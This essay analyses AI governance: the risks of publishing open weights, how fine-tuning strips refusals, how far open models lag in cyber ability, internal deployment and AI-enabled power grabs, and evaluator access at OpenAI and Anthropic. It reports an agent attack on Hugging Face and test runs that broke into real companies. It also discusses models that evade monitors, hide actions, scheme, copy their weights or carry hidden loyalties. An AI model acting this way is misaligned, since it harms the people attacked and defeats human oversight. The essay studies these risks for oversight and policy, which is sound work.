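A company that publishes a model's weights has to be right about the model's dangers for as long as anybody keeps a copy. After release, people write better software around the model, train it on new material and discover abilities that the company's tests missed. Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year. A model as able as one that needs a rack of rented chips today may soon run on a home computer, where no hosting company can notice what the owner does with it.

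Until then, developers could work with hosting companies to monitor how people use open models, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests. Monitoring might catch careless criminals, but it would miss anyone careful enough to use private hardware.

A model keeps its refusals when its weights are published, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training cut the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-oss model to nearly zero without making it less capable. Researchers have tried to build refusals that resist such training, but most attempts have failed within a few hundred training steps, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

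### How much harm does a release add?

An open model can be dangerous without making the world much more dangerous, if criminals could already do the same things with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues call the difference marginal risk, and propose six steps for estimating it:

1. **Threat:** who might do what, and with what resources?
2. **Existing risk:** how far can they already do it without open models?
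3. **Existing defences:** what protects people now?
4. **Added risk:** what does the open model make possible beyond older tools, web searches or closed models?
5. **Ease of defence:** how easily could people protect themselves against the addition?
6. **Uncertainty:** what does the answer take for granted?

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They considered those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

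In their cyber example, Kapoor and colleagues considered attackers who use a model to find flaws in software. Attackers already had programs that automated this. Defenders ran the same programs on their own code, paid outsiders to report flaws, and layered their protections so that a single flaw was not enough for an attack to succeed. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that closed models would reliably stop attackers, since looking for flaws is often legitimate work. Defence seemed fairly easy to them because defenders could use the models too and knew their own systems better. They judged the added risk low, provided that defenders kept better access than attackers to the best tools and that more capable models did not give attackers the advantage.

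By 2026 that judgement needed revising. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use such tools, but not how much the tools helped them. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had run a similar campaign with Claude, a closed model.

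The same steps lead to a different result for a person with little training who wants to make a known pathogen. Much of the information was public before language models existed, but laboratory skill is harder to acquire. Existing defences include DNA suppliers that screen orders and health agencies that watch for outbreaks. As for added risk, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet alone.

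Models have since become better at the practical side. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Answering questions about an experiment is still easier than carrying it out, so this does not prove that a novice would succeed. But the fifth step looks much worse here than for software. A company can repair a software flaw in days, while vaccinating a population takes years, as Amodei pointed out in July.

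Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of. It can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Suppose ten companies in turn each publish a model that scores two points higher on some dangerous skill than the best open model then available. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the last model scores 20 points higher than the best one available before the first release. Wallace and colleagues also warned of this, and advised publishers to consider absolute risk as well.

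### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Companies that publish weights have usually reported how often the model refuses dangerous requests, but that is a poor guide to how it will behave after somebody retrains it. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained the larger of its two versions to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least $1 million worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

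The comparison model was o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. A model rated "High" in biology could give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly equalled o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

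Training for cyberattacks achieved less. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The model hardly improved on the harder challenges they had kept back for testing. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security.

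Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The study is good evidence about refusals, since the researchers assumed from the start that an attacker would remove them, but it is weaker evidence about the worst an attacker could do. The researchers admitted that their training sets were small and their supporting software simple, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model. However, they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could already do, because they did not retrain those models.

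The reassuring cyber result also soon stopped being a reliable guide to other open models. If a model fails at hacking because it is bad at long tasks in general, any company that builds a better office assistant will also remove the obstacle to hacking. Within a year, open models were working through simulated attacks that would take an expert many hours.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

OpenAI had also cut several sets of biology documents by about half before it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without the cut. Half of a large collection may still be enough to learn from.

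O'Brien and colleagues, who included researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed much more of the training data. Their program searched hundreds of millions of documents for terms linked to dangerous biology, and about 8 per cent contained at least two. In the strictest version of the experiment, they excluded all of these documents from training. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones during the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

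The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They tested them with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard version of this test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format, where they judged each answer separately, but filtering did not reduce their other knowledge.

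The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly weakened a rival safeguard, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

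These results make filtering the most promising protection for open weights so far, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or around $70 at $2 per chip-hour, whereas Wallace and colleagues had imagined an attacker with over $1 million. Filtering defeated this cheap attempt at retraining, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would defeat a well-funded one. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

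A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, helped with this, but no combination they tried withstood both retraining and supplied text. They argued that if a model has to look something up, a person could look it up without the model. That argument is fair for single facts but less convincing for a model that can explain 20 papers to a beginner and answer questions about them.

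Filtering would probably work less well against hacking. A model needs to understand how programs fail in order to repair them, so removing everything useful to an attacker would also make it a worse programmer.

### How far open models trail

Even if a developer keeps its weights private, the public may not have to wait long for a similar open-weight model. Researchers measure this wait, called the open-weight lag, as the time between the release of an open model and the release of the first closed model that scored as high on the same test.

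Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind. The score for any single model is rough, and Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi ran from about 148 to 159. Epoch put the average lag for the leading open models since January 2026 at four months.

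| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber figures for July come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or reverse-engineering a program, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also ran both models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The models' safeguards barely interfered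 with the testing.

The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, although DeepSeek was the weakest of the three.

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level. The institute probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also warned that its results do not apply to other abilities. A model that is four months behind at hacking might have a shorter or much longer lag in biology.

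An open model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, because it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51. But by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest American models. If closed models start improving twice as fast, the same four-month lag will represent twice as much progress.

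AISI would not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two closed models that had made unusually large jumps in April 2026. Early test results were mixed. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The Decoder reported that its safeguards blocked none of this work. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Its developer, Z.ai, found in its own tests that only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were better at writing exploits, Axios reported, and Anthropic later called it nearly equal to Mythos at this. On Epoch's broader cyber index, it was six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 may simply be better at writing exploits than at other kinds of hacking.

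### What a four-month head start buys

A lag gives defenders time to prepare if they can use the closed model first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the clearest case. It had fixed 22 security flaws with help from Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 in a single Firefox release with an early version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then giving only to selected organisations. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as highly severe and fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

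Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that, besides finding the flaws, the team had to remove duplicates, track each bug and fit the process into its existing system for handling security reports. After that, users still had to install the update.

A simple calculation shows how much these delays matter. Assume that:

- a developer gives a closed model to selected software makers, and four months later offers everyone else a filtered version;
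- the model can find 300 flaws in each maker's product;
- each maker issues 75 fixes at the end of every month, and so finishes in four months;
- each month, half the computers that still lack a fix install it;
- attackers get no useful help until an open model of equal ability appears, and can then find every remaining flaw.

The table gives the number of flaws still open on an average computer on the day the open model appears.

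| Open model appears after | Maker with early access | Maker that waited four months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 141 | 300 |
| 7 months | 18 | 206 |
| 8 months | 9 | 141 |
| 11 months | 1 | 18 |

The first two rows use AISI's range and count the lag from the day the selected makers get the model. With a four-month lag, a maker with early access has just issued its last fixes, but nearly half the flaws are still open because users have not finished installing them. After three more months, the number of open flaws falls by seven-eighths. Time to install fixes is therefore as valuable as time to find flaws.

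The last two rows assume that imitators can't start until the public release, which would delay the open model by another four months. Holding Mythos back did not visibly delay imitators, so the first two rows look more realistic.

The second column shows the downside of choosing a few defenders. If the developer had given everyone the filtered version on the first day, every maker would have had the numbers in the first column. Waiting four months is worthwhile only if, in that time, attackers would have got enough past the filters to outweigh the lost preparation. If the filters were perfect, the restriction would only hurt the makers left out.

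The calculation favors defenders too much in one respect, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix instead of finding it independently. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in Firefox's code but had not yet sent users the update. A company that issues hundreds of fixes in a month gives attackers that many hints, so it has to get the updates to its users much faster than before.

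### Two conclusions from a short lag

Some people think a lag of a few months means that withholding weights achieves little. During the July dispute over banning Chinese open models, The Next Web argued that restricting one kind of model takes the ability away only from people who follow the rules. It pointed out that Anthropic had made a similar argument in June, when the US government restricted its models and the company replied that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

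That argument is strong for a developer in the middle of the field, because keeping a model private protects hardly anyone if three equally capable open models already exist. It is much weaker for the leader, since the lag exists partly because the leading companies keep their weights private. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, there would have been no lag for that model, and Mozilla would have had no head start.

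AISI draws the opposite conclusion from the same lag. It sees a short period in which defenders should prepare, because safeguards on closed models will soon stop protecting anyone from such abilities. The programmer who blogs as jyn made the same case when a smaller version of GLM-5.3 came out in September. Jyn thought AI could find and repair most flaws in time, but that getting the repairs installed would be the hard part. The calculation above supports that view.

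Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems able to stop one such attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, calls that overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different victims, since Hugging Face employs many engineers who can run a model in an emergency, while a hospital may have equipment that nobody has updated for years.

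For hacking, then, a publisher could reasonably release a dangerous model once defenders have had a similar one for long enough. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai took a step in this direction by delaying the publication of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk. Under the assumptions above, the number of flaws left on users' computers halves with each month of delay after all the fixes are out. But a delay helps only if no other company releases an equally capable model in the meantime. It also does little to protect software that nobody maintains, because anyone who finds such software can still use the published weights to attack it.

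Biology has no comparable schedule. If preparing for an engineered pandemic takes five years, a four-month head start covers less than 7 per cent of the time. A publisher would need good evidence that the model cannot give serious help even after retraining and with the scientific literature at hand. Wallace and colleagues could provide some evidence of that kind for gpt-oss because it was not very capable. They expected that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and said that publishers would then need new safeguards. Filtering is the best candidate, but nobody has yet shown that it can protect a frontier model from a well-funded attacker. Until somebody does, publishing a model that could help a novice make a pandemic virus would be a gamble, because the developer could not recall the weights.

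## Who can check a system that the public never sees?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians could check this work without using the model, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But they could not learn from the manuscripts how the model behaved when working unsupervised, or what else OpenAI's staff were doing with it.

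Before a developer releases a model, it can use the model internally to help build the next one, while legislators and journalists judge AI by older models. At SSI, this period of internal use may last until the company builds superintelligence. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them shortly before release is not enough.

Staff also use a model differently from customers, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). They may run it in a different configuration, such as one without the product's filters. They may also connect it to the company's own systems and give it high-stakes work, such as helping to train the next model. When a fault appears in a public product, criticism often pushes the company to fix it. Outsiders seldom hear of an internal fault unless the company reports it or the damage reaches them,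 as happened with Hugging Face.

### From a private lead to unaccountable power

Some researchers fear that a company could use unreleased AI to gain power that nobody else could check. Apollo Research set out one version of the argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). In this scenario, a company uses its best AI to automate its own research, so each model speeds up work on the next. This can continue without any public releases, so the company's lead can grow without outsiders noticing. The company then turns its lead into wealth and influence, and by the time a government understands what has happened, the company may be too powerful to regulate.

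*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, extends the argument to the seizure of a state. Its summary starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people, including soldiers who can refuse to shoot and civil servants who can refuse to sign. If AI could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

They describe three ways this could happen. The head of an AI company or a government could build an AI workforce loyal only to that person. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that others, including the army, then use widely. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to a model that is better than any human expert at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. The third way depends most directly on secrecy, because rivals with a similar model could resist.

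The two reports proposed different safeguards. Apollo wanted companies to write down who may use an internal model and for what, create a board to oversee that use, and watch for models that scheme against their developers. It also wanted them to share selected information with governments and plan with them for emergencies. Davidson and colleagues wanted AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They wanted governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

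The argument depends on a lead that is large and well hidden, but so far the leading companies have rarely been more than a few months apart. If automation made research ten times faster, however, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Hiding that lead would be hard for a company with thousands of employees, some of whom would object or talk to the press, but SSI has about 50. Automation also reduces the number of people who need to know, so a lead would become easier to hide as it grew.

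### What published weights and products reveal

Supporters of open weights answer that publishing a model stops any one company from controlling it. This is true of the published model, but power also depends on how many copies someone can run. A company with 100,000 chips can run a thousand times as many copies as a university with 100. The company may also keep a better model to itself, as Meta did in 2026 when it published Muse Glimmer but not Muse Wonder. Open weights still check a company's power when its private lead is short, because everyone else has a model nearly as good, but they would be a weak check if the lead grew to several years.

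Publishing a model also lets anyone search it for hidden loyalties, though they might miss a well-hidden one. Davidson and colleagues asked for less than publication. A company could share its best system with a few branches of government and outside testers without giving the weights to criminals.

Companies that sell products can say that millions of customers and the press test them. Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days. A product also gives outsiders a minimum estimate of what its developer can do, and the developer's wish to earn money from a model limits how long it keeps the model private. Still, during the four months before Anthropic sold its first Mythos-class model to the public, most customers could test only older models. Even after a launch, customers can't test the unfiltered version that staff use.

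### The laws that reach internal use

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes the most explicit duties. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about what 100,000 chips do in a month if each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of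 any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they report them.

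The law sets the topics a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise. In a list that Mowshowitz reprinted, Nathan Calvin complained that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has shown that it will write one document for the law and a different one "for real". The public also cannot read the quarterly summaries, which the law exempts from requests for state records.

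SSI may be exempt from most of these duties, however powerful its models become. A company that sells nothing is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue, so California would not require it to provide a framework or quarterly summaries. It would still have to report critical incidents if it trained a model above the computing threshold. The revenue test reduces paperwork for small firms, but it also exempts companies without products, whose work is the hardest for outsiders to see.

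New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law, including the duties on internal use and the $500 million threshold. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

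The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign promise to assess severe risks throughout a model's development. By the time they put the model on the European market, they must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they have used it, including to develop or oversee other models. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

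European regulators would therefore learn a good deal about internal use, but often only when the product was released. The code gives them much less power over a model that never goes on sale. A recital in the AI Act, which guides courts in interpreting the law, exempts many purely internal models but adds that the relevant duties should always apply to those with systemic risk. It is unclear how regulators could apply that to an American laboratory with no European product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes the general pattern, in which companies have to disclose little about development and internal use, and most duties begin with external release.

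In November, Amodei proposed that the law require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). States can also sue after an incident. California sued OpenAI that month, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would never show a visiting evaluator, but usually long after the harm has occurred.

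### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control in the accord. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator examines the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and is responsible for making sure the company acts on them.

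The accord covers unreleased models because its first layer includes training. The reporting line to the board is also useful, since OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack and had not acted on all of them. But the government does not appoint a common auditor, and the accord does not prescribe a single method of testing. Each company can choose who examines it and agree the terms privately. Neither SSI nor any Chinese developer signed the accord.

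### What Anthropic has granted

Amodei had proposed a more demanding kind of outside check on 12 September, in which embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company with lasting access like an employee's. They would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported. Regulators station these examiners inside large banks, which cannot choose or dismiss them.

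On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic fears its designs could leak because METR also works with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share design information when the stakes justify it. It encourages staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

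METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove passages only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a cut goes too far. These terms are much better than those of METR's industry-wide pilot earlier in 2026, which allowed companies to drop out without anyone announcing it, as METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

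Even without a veto, Anthropic can leave readers with little to check. It withheld evidence behind METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so readers know the evidence exists but have to trust METR about what it means.

### What OpenAI has granted

Before Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, the company had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. No customer could have told OpenAI about this flaw. OpenAI said that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators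 had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose its redactions.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access like an employee's | No customer data or model designs; narrow redactions |
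| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about biological and chemical weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer; six people for four months | Approved staff only; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
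| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studying models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that models do not subvert controls even in demanding tests, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns in conversations, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an employee told Apollo that somebody had switched off a monitor. If OpenAI refuses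 to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought their access was nothing like an employee's. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, though such checks were a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outsiders investigating a missed warning would probably want to start with those messages.

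OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This reply would be more persuasive if OpenAI had described the programme from the start as a first step towards Altman's promise. Instead, it presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which commits it to much less.

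OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Former employees in a dispute with the company are not neutral witnesses, but OpenAI's own terms confirm that the access is less than an employee's. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, remaining staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

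### Who pays the evaluators

Both companies choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what those evaluators published. It is even harder for evaluators to be independent when the company they evaluate pays them. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said the money should eventually come from a common fund or governments.

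More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the day of that announcement. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business, because it also helps large companies adopt Claude. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and by August had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. David Sacks and others still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Most people qualified to inspect a leading laboratory have worked with somebody there, because the field is so small.

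### Audits in place of release

A closed developer could offer an audit in place of public scrutiny, and in some ways the audit would be better. Before any release, an evaluator inside the company can see the training data, the monitoring records and the model without its filters, none of which the public ever sees. For example, only an insider could have found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring.

Evaluators have much less time than the public, however. In Anthropic's own records, six test runs out of 141,006 had broken into real companies. If six evaluators each read 50 randomly chosen runs a day for four months, they would get through about 24,000, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of missing all six. They therefore have to let AI read for them. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack did so, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI's reports were often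 "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

SSI is not known to have invited any evaluators. Its small staff and single goal would make it easier to inspect than OpenAI, but its main asset is a set of secret ideas about how models learn, and an evaluator might need to understand those ideas to judge whether the result was safe. Even Anthropic, which has a large business besides its secrets, keeps its model designs from METR. SSI would have to show outsiders more than Anthropic does, and a leak would hurt it more. It let Nvidia see its research before Nvidia invested, so it can evidently share secrets under contract when it has a strong enough reason. As long as it sells nothing, neither customers nor current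 laws give it a comparable reason to let in an auditor.

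## Which route can pay for AGI?

A laboratory without customers still has to pay for chips and researchers. AI developers have four main costs. The first is computing for research experiments, many of which produce no useful result. The second is the final training run, which produces the finished model. The third is inference, or running that model for users, which costs more as use grows, whereas the cost of a training run doesn't depend on how many people use the model. The fourth is staff, from researchers to salespeople.

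Experiments were probably OpenAI's largest computing expense in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on computing that year, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to inference. Final training runs for the models it released accounted for a minority of the $5 billion. A rival that already knew how to build those models could have built them for a fraction of what OpenAI spent working out how.

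Even a final training run, which can last months, may fail. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

### Customers and the investors they attract

OpenAI began as a non-profit, but in March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. It wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while serving its mission. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

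Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead. Eleven months later, it was selling access to GPT-3. In October 2025, it replaced its capped-profit arrangement with ordinary shares that have no limit on returns.

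A product brings in money from customers and also attracts much more from investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. OpenAI would need three years to earn that much at its third-quarter rate of revenue, and it spends more than it earns.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Source of the figures |
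|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Loss of $8.1 billion | Audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million | Prospectus, interim figures |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million | Prospectus, interim figures |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | About $6.7 billion | Loss of $10.1 billion | Investor documents seen by the press |
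| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion | Investor documents seen by the press |

American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of the interim figures, though a company still takes a legal risk if it misstates the interim figures. The OpenAI figures come from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Unaudited figures can change quickly. In October OpenAI put its revenue at about $50 billion a year, roughly $20 billion less than investors had heard a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*.

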